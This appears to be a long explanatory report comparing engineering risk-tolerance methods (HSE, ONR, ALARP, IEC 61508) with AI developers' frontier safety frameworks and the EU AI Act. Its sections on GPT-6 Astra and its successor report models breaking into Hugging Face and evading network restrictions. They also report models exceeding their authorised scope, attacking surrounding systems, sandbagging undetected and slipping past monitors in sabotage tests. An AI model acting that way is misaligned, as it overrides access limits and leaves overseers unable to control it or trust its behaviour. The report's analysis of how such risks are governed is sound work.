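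Unlike ISO/IEC, ONR distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". Tolerating a risk means keeping it under review and reducing it further when possible, while accepting it means being content with it as it stands.

HSE's limits apply to work activities in general. ONR has separate limits for deaths from radiation accidents at nuclear sites.

| Event, and its probability per year | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
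|---|---|---|
| Work activities kill a particular worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Work activities kill a particular member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Radiation accidents at a nuclear site kill a particular person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Radiation accidents at a nuclear site kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The nuclear figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million are one person's yearly probability of death from all possible radiation accidents at the site combined, not the probability of an accident. Like most of ONR's limits, they are guidance for its inspectors rather than law, although some limits on radiation doses are legally binding.

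HSE says that its three regions combine three ways of deciding how much risk is too much. The first gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, which sets an upper limit on risk. Used alone, it can lead regulators to spend heavily on unrealistic worst cases. The second compares costs with benefits, which sets no upper limit on the risk that one person may bear. The third requires the best available technology, which might mean that a furniture workshop has to be as clean as a medicine factory. HSE gives the most weight to the right to protection at the top and to the comparison of costs and benefits lower down, and it uses technical standards throughout.

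### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a risk is below the upper limit, British law requires a company to reduce it further "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually express this as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The company must take a precaution unless that sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

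In an invented example, a guard rail would remove a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of one death for 20 years, preventing 0.002 deaths on average. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £4,000. Under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, the company would not install a rail costing £10,000. But if "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, it must install the rail unless it costs more than £40,000.

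ONR uses the factor of ten as a starting point for high risks, based on evidence given to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. It has no formula for when a disproportion becomes gross and decides case by case. It doesn't allow a company to leave out a measure just because the company can't afford it.

Inspectors often avoid the calculation by starting from "relevant good practice", meaning standards that the regulator already recognises as satisfying the law. Following these is often enough for common hazards. ONR compares old plants with modern standards, but rebuilding an old reactor may cost far more than designing a new one to meet them, so an old plant can pass the legal test at a level of risk that would be unlawful in a new one.

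The company's duty to reduce risk continues below the lower limit, in the broadly acceptable region, although ONR's inspectors don't usually look for improvements there.

### Where the numbers came from

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft revision of its guidance to inspectors, traces the regions to "actual industrial information". HSE's accident figures for 1999/2000 illustrate the kind of information involved. The yearly risk of death was about 1 in 14,600 for workers in mining and quarrying, 1 in 21,400 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. Even the most dangerous of these industries was well below the 1 in 1,000 limit, so for most employers the ALARP duty requires more than the limit does.

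Comparing a new risk with those that workers already face is close to Starr's method, and likewise doesn't show whether the existing risks were reasonable. Regulators have supplemented it with expert opinion and public argument. In 1983, a study group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded that a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of death at work might be acceptable. International radiation experts considered this when they set their dose limit for workers. According to the University of Glasgow, a worker who received the maximum of 20 millisieverts every year would not exceed that risk until retirement age. Working out which dose corresponds to that risk is a scientific problem, but the study group was making a judgement when it said the risk might be acceptable.

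Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out its thinking on tolerable risk. HSE responded in 1988 with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, which compared nuclear risks with others. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says its accident limits came from British policy statements and arguments at public inquiries. HSE similarly says that the boundaries between its regions of risk come from "much deliberation and negotiation" and reflect what the people involved value and what is practicable. It adds that a society may tolerate different risks in war and in peace.

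Regulators sometimes act on public concern even when the measured risk is low. In 1993, four young people died while canoeing in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. Few people had died in such activities, and Britain normally reserved licensing for dangerous operations such as making explosives. But a public consultation showed that people wanted tighter control of companies that run adventure activities for children, and licensing began in 1996. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counted the concern itself as a reason to act, though someone who cares only about expected deaths will think this a poor use of effort.

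ONR's draft also raises several of the radiation doses below which inspectors should stop seeking improvements, though it keeps the accident limits in the table. For people living off the site, the figure for normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR (2026) bases the increases on the doses around real sites, how accurately they can be measured, and what it considers a proportionate use of its attention. It has not claimed that radiation is less harmful than it used to think. ONR said in *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) that it expected to publish the final version in December 2026. It plans to update the framework after a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

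### Safety integrity levels

Once a regulator or company has chosen a tolerable level of risk, engineers can calculate how reliable each protective device must be. They often express the result as a safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4. For devices needed no more than about once a year, IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines these grades by the probability that the device fails when needed. Level 1 allows a failure probability of 1% to 10%, and each higher level divides that range by ten, so level 4 allows 0.001% to 0.01%.

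A hypothetical chemical reactor overheats once a year. An automatic valve should then shut off the supply, but if it fails, the reactor explodes and kills the operator on duty. The expected number of deaths a year is the number of times the reactor overheats, multiplied by the probability that the valve fails, multiplied by the deaths per failure. With one overheating a year and one death per failure, the expected number of deaths a year equals the probability that the valve fails.

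If the company will tolerate 0.0005 deaths a year, or one every 2,000 years, the valve may fail at most 0.05% of the time, which requires level 3. If it will tolerate 0.005 deaths a year, or one every 200 years, the valve may fail 0.5% of the time and level 2 is enough. Any competent engineer who starts from the same figures will get the same answer. But nothing about the valve or the reactor determines which death rate the company should tolerate, and the stricter limit will probably mean paying for spare parts and more frequent tests.

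British limits would narrow the choice a little. If the same operator were always on duty, the looser target would expose that person to a 1 in 200 risk of death a year, five times HSE's limit for workers. If five operators shared the work equally, each would face a 1 in 1,000 risk, which is at the limit, but the expected number of deaths would be the same.

The calculation also depends on facts that someone has to establish, such as how often the reactor overheats. If it overheated ten times a year instead of once, the valve would have to be ten times as reliable to meet the same target. Software complicates the calculation because it doesn't wear out like a valve. It may work perfectly until a situation arises that its programmers overlooked, so the standard also prescribes how developers should design and check it.

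### Applying the method to AI

The valve has one function, a failure rate that engineers can estimate from tests and maintenance records, and a worst case that they can describe in advance. Some AI systems nearly fit this description. One example is a camera system that stops a saw whenever a hand gets near the blade. Engineers can test it on thousands of images, and they know what happens when it fails.

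A general-purpose model doesn't have a defined use. The same model might write code, answer medical questions and operate other software. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most standards for managing AI risk predate such models. They also find that methods for predicting misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on its instructions and the tools and systems people connect to it. Most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically.

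A model without a defined use has no single failure rate. Testers can measure how often it recommends a dangerous drug dose in answer to a fixed set of questions. To be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would need roughly 30,000 answers without a failure, and the questions would have to resemble those that real users ask. They would still learn little about how often the same model writes insecure code.

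Deliberate misuse is harder still to express as a rate. ONR doesn't apply its numerical framework to nuclear security, because attacks planned by an "intelligent adversary" are hard to estimate numerically. It judges the threat and the possible consequences qualitatively. Critics of numerical limits for AI can point out that the nuclear industry, usually the model for such limits, doesn't use them for sabotage.

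A general-purpose model also has no agreed worst case. A wrong answer about a recipe might ruin a dinner, but the same model might also control equipment at a power station. The possibility of human extinction can dominate a calculation of expected deaths, since a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Two assessors who disagree about whether extinction is possible could get very different totals even if they agreed about every test result.

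Developers can avoid much of the problem by approving a model for one use, with limited tools and in a setting they understand. Khlaaf and Myers West want models in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the existing thresholds for those systems. They reject average human performance as a substitute because AI systems fail differently and less predictably than people. They also object that nobody with democratic authority has set a risk tolerance for AI. A legislature could set one, but that wouldn't give engineers a reliable failure rate.

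Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, think developers can set numerical limits on risk despite these difficulties. In the long run, they want developers to state risk tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. For now, they would describe a harmful scenario in words and put a number only on its probability, such as a limit of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

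To apply the limit, a developer would break the scenario into steps, such as a criminal group finding a weakness in a company's software, and estimate the probability of each. It would then choose a test of the model's abilities as a warning sign, and work out how effective its safeguards must be once the model reaches a given score. Where data are missing, Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys of experts. A developer might ask the experts which hacking task a model would have to be able to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of infecting a large company by ten percentage points.

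Risk estimates can be useful even without a long record of accidents. Nuclear engineers have seen few severe accidents, so they estimate the risk by combining the probabilities of smaller failures. They have failure records for parts such as pumps and valves, but many of the steps in a scenario of AI harm lack comparable records because they are decisions by criminals or untested effects of a new model.

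Errors in these steps multiply. In a hypothetical case, criminals attempt 20 attacks on infrastructure a year. Experts estimate that in each attempt there is a 20% chance that the criminals use the model, a 10% chance that it then gives them crucial help, and a 5% chance that the attack succeeds as a result. The chance of at least one such success in a year is about 2%, well below the 10% limit. If each of the three percentages should have been three times as high, that chance is about 42%. Estimates this uncertain can still help find the weakest step or compare two safeguards, but they can't reliably show that a model is within the limit.

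Campos and colleagues offer their limit of a 10% chance per year only as an illustration, and they say that AI developers should justify any large departure from the standards of other industries. Their limit is 10,000 times ONR's limit for nuclear accidents that kill 100 or more people, although damage to infrastructure need not kill anyone. The American aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

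When the probability of harm is too uncertain, ONR's draft allows inspectors to focus on the hazard instead. AI developers do something similar when they use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger specified precautions. Campos and colleagues reported in 2025 that no developer had stated a risk tolerance of the kind they recommend. Each developer's tolerance was implicit in the safeguards it chose, so outsiders would have trouble identifying it.

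## How AI developers define severe harm and acceptable risk

The companies that build the most capable AI models write their own rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. These rules, known as frontier safety frameworks, cover only a small part of what can go wrong with a model. Developers promised them at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework.

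### What counts as severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set the threshold this high so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and it handles lesser harms under other rules. If a model helped someone poison 200 people, the harm would not be severe by this definition. Anthropic gave almost the same figures when it introduced its policy in 2023, and added that the model must directly cause the devastation.

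OpenAI uses a much lower figure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI notes there that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a trade news report, the legal document counts any single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The 200 poisonings would therefore qualify as catastrophic under this framework but not under the other.

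A capability gets onto OpenAI's main list of risks only if the company can also measure it and describe a plausible path from it to severe harm. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, and OpenAI must think it could not have happened in that way or on that scale with the tools of 2021. Three areas met these conditions in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons without classified information.

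Some of these conditions have little to do with how much people might suffer. A danger that nobody knows how to measure may be as great as one with a good test, but OpenAI won't track it as closely. The conditions may also exclude slow harms. If a chatbot with 500 million users gravely injured one in every 100,000 of them over several years, for instance by encouraging eating disorders, the 5,000 victims would meet OpenAI's figure. But the harm would be gradual and partly treatable, so it would probably fail the last condition.

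OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025. It argued that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that society would have to respond but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation in the September 2025 version of its framework, and OpenAI covers it in the document it wrote for regulators. A campaign that destroyed trust in an election might kill nobody and cost little money, so whether it is severe depends on whether the definition includes damage to institutions as well as deaths and financial losses.

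### Rules for everyday harm

Most harmful conversations with a chatbot fall far below these levels. OpenAI deals with many of them through its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The Singaporean news outlet CNA reported that the version of 29 October 2026 has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

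The Preparedness Framework leads to a decision about a whole model, whereas the Model Spec guides each answer. Suppose a user plans to cross a mountain range alone in winter and asks for a route. Refusing might reduce the chance of an accident, but it would override a decision that is the user's to make. A model that balances safety and autonomy might give the route and explain how to check for avalanches. Nobody sets a number of deaths at which such advice becomes unacceptable, so in practice the accepted risk depends on how the model balances these values over millions of conversations.

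OpenAI said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, so finding out how much everyday harm the company tolerates would require studying the models' answers as well as the rules.

### How a capability threshold replaces a risk threshold

A risk threshold for biological attacks would be a probability, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance per year that someone uses the model to kill thousands of people. OpenAI gives no such number and decides by other means.

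OpenAI's staff begin by describing how a severe harm could come about. For example, someone with basic scientific training may want to make a known pathogen but be unable to fix problems in the laboratory. Staff then work out what a model would have to do to remove that obstacle, and they make this ability the threshold. They build tests of related skills and choose in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, reviews the scores and any other evidence. It can decide whether the model has the ability or ask for more tests.

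OpenAI sets two thresholds in each area. A model that reaches "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human intervention |
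| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Outperforms human research scientists, or sustains progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months |

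A safety authority could regulate stepladders in a similar way by requiring a handrail on every ladder over two metres tall. Inspectors can measure a ladder's height, but they can only estimate the chance of a fall. By choosing two metres rather than three, the authority would still be accepting some number of falls from shorter ladders, even if it never stated that number.

Capability is also an imperfect guide to risk. If a model gave each novice who tried to make a weapon a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected number of weapons would be 0.001 a year with ten attempts a year and 0.1 with a thousand. The risk would be a hundred times greater even though the model hadn't changed. OpenAI partly allows for this by reassessing a model when the conditions of its release change significantly, for example if the company lets customers retrain it.

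To avoid underestimating a model, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, using the most powerful settings and the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better methods. Deciding whether the score means a novice could make a weapon is harder than obtaining the score, and for this OpenAI relies on what it calls "holistic judgment".

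### The test for going ahead

OpenAI will release a model that has crossed a threshold once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff write a report on each way the harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well they work, and the risk that remains. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee, can accept or reject. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the group's recommendation as being about whether a model is "safe enough to deploy".

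"Sufficiently" has the same function here as "tolerable" in ISO/IEC's definition of safety, except that OpenAI doesn't tie it to the values of society. Two members of the group could agree that the safeguards would stop 99% of attempted misuse but disagree about whether that was enough, and neither could use the framework to prove the other wrong.

Google DeepMind's 2025 version was similar. The company called its thresholds "critical capability levels". If a model reached one, the company planned to make it generally available only after a corporate governance body judged the safety case adequate. Like "sufficiently", the word "adequate" leaves that body to decide how much risk is acceptable.

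### Marginal risk

Companies sometimes judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a devastating cyberattack was 1% before capable models existed, and models already on the market have raised it to 3%. A company now wants to release another model of about the same ability. If it were the only capable model, it would have raised the chance from 1% to 3%, so its marginal risk against the old baseline is two percentage points. Its marginal risk against the current baseline is only 0.2 points, because attackers already have the other models and the release would raise the chance from 3% to 3.2%.

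The calculation is correct with either baseline. The old one helps assess how dangerous this kind of model is, and the current one helps assess what a single company would achieve by withholding its model. A company that wants to release the model has an obvious reason to prefer the current baseline.

OpenAI uses both a fixed baseline and a moving one. Its High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Because that date is fixed, a dangerous ability still counts as dangerous when many models have it. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold, and that baseline changes with every release.

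If ten developers each release a model that adds 0.4 percentage points of risk, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they add four points. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers measure their risk relative to competitors, which could lower standards across the industry. A limit on total risk would prevent this, but someone with authority over all ten companies would have to set it.

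### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI has also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

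The last requirement would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other's safeguards, since each would have to stay stricter than the other. It gives less protection against a third company with no rules, because safeguards can be stricter than that company's and still be weak.

Other developers have made similar exceptions. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same threshold without equivalent measures. Anthropic went further with version 3 of its policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate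 safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A reasonable argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the world may face the same dangerous abilities a few months later, with the careless developer in the lead. A developer with a long lead loses less by pausing and is less likely to be overtaken.

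But every developer in a close race can make this argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause. The risk people bear then depends on the least cautious company that can keep up. ONR doesn't excuse a nuclear operator that can't afford a safety measure, and presumably wouldn't excuse one because a competitor had a cheaper reactor. But ONR can make both operators comply, while no AI developer can make its rivals do so. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's complaint that it had paused training without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards, and its proposal for common limits.

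### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that, based on preliminary tests and the views of experts, it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. This is a weaker finding than that Astra has those abilities, and a company that acts on it accepts that some of its precautions may prove unnecessary. OpenAI restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, began monitoring all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that did not meet the new requirements.

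Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level. The company had planned to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra came before the update. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and it kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. A strict reader could call this a breach of the commitment to halt, but OpenAI could answer that it only suspected Critical abilities at the time.

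OpenAI confirmed the suspicion on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-defended browser. It also gained full control of a well-defended operating system from an ordinary user account.

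Other specialists could in principle check these results. However, the threshold requires such attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the expert trials that OpenAI described involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether this was enough, and it erred on the side of caution by deciding that it was.

In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and it released the model two days later. The safeguards had to address misuse by people and harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for Sol. In another set of tests, a model could attack the surrounding computer systems instead of doing a very hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did.

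It is hard to say whether a 91.5% refusal rate is enough. If an attacker made ten attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 59%. But the attempts wouldn't be independent, and OpenAI also uses software that looks for cyber abuse, stricter rules for suspicious accounts, and limits on who can use the most advanced abilities. The refusal rate therefore doesn't measure how likely a serious attack is. In its announcements, OpenAI didn't estimate that probability or say what refusal rate would have been too low.

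OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published alongside Astra, reported one finding that counted against the model's release. Astra's written reasoning was a less reliable guide to misbehaviour than Sol's. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past them during sabotage tasks. Monitoring was one of the safeguards, so a more cautious assessor might have wanted a delay. OpenAI pointed out that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

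According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the limits on Astra would also stop some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own security weaknesses. A hospital that can't use the model for this may stay open to attack for longer, while another organisation is safer because criminals can't use the model either. Better tests could measure both effects, but OpenAI would still have to decide how much risk to leave the hospital with.

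### GPT-6.1 Astra and the promised rewrite

OpenAI made the opposite decision about Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had dropped the planned October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, named it as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

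GPT-6.1 Astra's problem seems to have been what it tended to do, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model can do. The framework does allow for this kind of reason, because OpenAI can count a model's obedience to instructions as a safeguard. But OpenAI appears to have published much less about this decision than about the earlier one. Without knowing how often GPT-6.1 Astra went beyond its instructions, or how often would have been acceptable, outsiders can't tell whether it was worse than Astra or the standard had become stricter.

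In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to change its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had not monitored the model behind the breach because it underestimated what the model could do. Any rule that ties precautions to a model's estimated ability has this weakness, because the precautions start too late if the estimate is too low.

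OpenAI appears not to have published the rewritten framework by late November 2026, although it had changed its practice. In its November post, it described a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. At each stage, the test is whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's abilities and access, which is close to the 2025 wording. OpenAI had also introduced safety cases and decided to train its most advanced models without live internet access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, adds that OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days in September, after one of them got around its network restrictions.

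### What outsiders found in the companies' documents

Stelling and colleagues rated the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, based mainly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each score with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on stating a risk tolerance. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them by any measurable condition.

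The frameworks were also vague about what the companies would do. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the gap can't be due to a lack of known methods.

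These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company with a vague document may still be careful in practice. The raters acknowledge that scoring also takes judgement. They worked at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, and took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, three of whom were also raters. Readers who doubt that AI companies should copy nuclear operators will give the percentages less weight, but the finding about undefined words doesn't depend on that comparison. The study also predates the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026.

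De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, studied 75 safety-related documents from three chatbot companies. They used critical discourse analysis, which interprets how language creates authority and makes some choices seem natural. In their reading, the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable if something went wrong. The documents presented risk as wide-ranging and urgent, and as something that companies should manage through internal committees, constant monitoring and gradual release. De and colleagues think this language makes the companies look like responsible guardians while limiting outside control.

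The Preparedness Framework fits part of this description, since OpenAI's own leaders make the final decision on every recommendation. But a company could use the same wording either to avoid outside control or to describe honestly how it works, and it is hard to tell which from the language alone. De and colleagues also start from a broad idea of safety that covers inclusion, equal access and accountability. By that standard, a document about mass-casualty attacks will look incomplete however well the company follows it.

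### Whether the science is ready for numbers

Developers can reply that nobody yet knows how to calculate these risks. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It argued that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. Ziosi and colleagues also find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the speed of technological change. A number based on guesswork could even do harm, because a company that claimed a one-in-a-million risk would look safer than one that admitted it didn't know.

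The ratings partly support this defence. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that adopted the best practices of all twelve would score 75% for governance, where developers can borrow from older industries, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. One explanation they offer is that the methods for risk analysis are still being developed.

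The defence is a better reason for not estimating a model's risk than for not saying how much risk would be acceptable. HSE could limit workers' risk of death to 1 in 1,000 a year without first calculating the risk in every British factory. A developer could publish the highest yearly chance it would accept of its models causing a thousand deaths, and admit that it can't yet show they stay below that limit. This would be embarrassing, and at first the limit might have little effect on its decisions. But outsiders could then argue about whether the limit was too high, which they can't do with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize".

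## How laws and regulators define harm and acceptable risk

AI developers mostly don't state how much risk they accept, and legislators have rarely set the level themselves or required developers to state it. Recent laws in Europe and America list the harms they cover, sometimes with exact figures, but usually leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer. China sets numerical limits for chatbots, but these apply to forbidden answers, not to deaths or damage.

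Two hypothetical cases help compare these rules. In the first, an electricity company puts an AI agent in charge of a regional network. The agent runs on one of the most capable models available. During a winter storm it misreads the state of the network and cuts the power for two days. Forty people die, some because their breathing equipment stops. Burst pipes and wrecked transformers cause $1.5 billion of damage.

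In the second case, large employers use a program to choose which applicants to interview. It picks 20,000 of 100,000 men and 17,000 of 100,000 equally qualified women. Nobody is physically hurt, but another 3,000 women would have had an interview if the program had picked them at the same rate as men.

### What the EU AI Act protects

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act's definitions, which the European Commission published online as *Article 3*, give risk the same meaning as in engineering but don't define harm. The rules on risk management refer to "health, safety or fundamental rights", which adds rights to the engineers' list as a separate item from safety. The hiring program therefore causes a harm that the Act covers but doesn't class as a safety harm.

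Lingevičius (2025), in *Fortifying Digital Europe*, argues that the EU uses the idea of risk to set political priorities. He says its AI policy is meant to protect fundamental rights, the democratic political system and safety. The policy excludes military uses, even though an AI weapon could kill people by mistake. This exclusion supports his view that deciding what to protect is a political choice, although estimates of how often a system fails could still be sound.

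Legislators themselves decided that some uses of AI were too risky to allow. Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned eight practices, including social scoring, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and inferring employees' emotions at work. The bans apply even when no one is physically injured, and none of them sets an acceptable failure rate.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, adds bans on AI that makes sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and on AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026. According to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a system built to make such images or material is illegal. A general image generator is also illegal if it foreseeably and reproducibly makes them and its provider hasn't taken "reasonable and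 adequate safety measures". Providers of general image generators must therefore still judge how many abusive images their filters can miss and still be adequate.

In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the campaign network EDRi called the new bans rushed and said that legislators should have used the Act's regular review process. The Commission's yearly review found the same gap, as a Portuguese government website reported in *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, but by then the negotiators had already agreed on the bans. EDRi also complained that companies may still export systems that are illegal inside the EU, so the dispute is also about whether the same harm counts when the victims live elsewhere.

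### "Judged to be acceptable"

The Act has a separate category for high-risk systems, whose providers must manage risk for as long as the system is in use. This category includes programs that select job applicants. It also includes safety components of electricity networks. The Act counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, so the network agent is probably high-risk too.

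The European Commission's *Article 9*, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. The measures must ensure that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable".

Article 9 doesn't specify who decides whether a risk is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, and the provider of a hiring program can certify its own compliance without an outside inspector. A national authority may later examine the records and disagree. During drafting, the European Parliament proposed that the risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable, which would have given the authority a firmer test, but the final text omits the word.

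The EU AI Act also leaves unclear how much cost matters in deciding whether a residual risk is acceptable. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets acceptable residual risk partly through Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") test, which takes cost into account. One part of Article 9 appears stricter, since it requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and doesn't mention cost. But Article 9 also refers to "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the measures, which a provider could cite if a technically feasible fix would ruin it financially.

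The Act requires providers to test their systems against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand. This stops a provider from setting a threshold just below a result it has already seen, but it doesn't determine what the threshold should be. The invented hiring program picks women at 85% of the rate for men, so it would pass if its provider had set the minimum at 80% and fail if the provider had set it at 90%. The thresholds must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so an authority could still reject 80% as too low, but it would have no number in the Act to support its argument.

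### Late standards and later deadlines

European standards bodies are writing technical standards that spell out these duties. Once the Commission accepts a standard, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching part of the law. A committee of specialists, many of them from companies, could therefore decide what "acceptable" means, unless it also leaves that decision to the provider.

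The standard a company uses can change what it counts as a risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51 is about harm to people. An employer using ISO 31000 might treat the 3,000 women mainly as a risk of lawsuits and bad publicity, and accept that risk if the program saves enough money.

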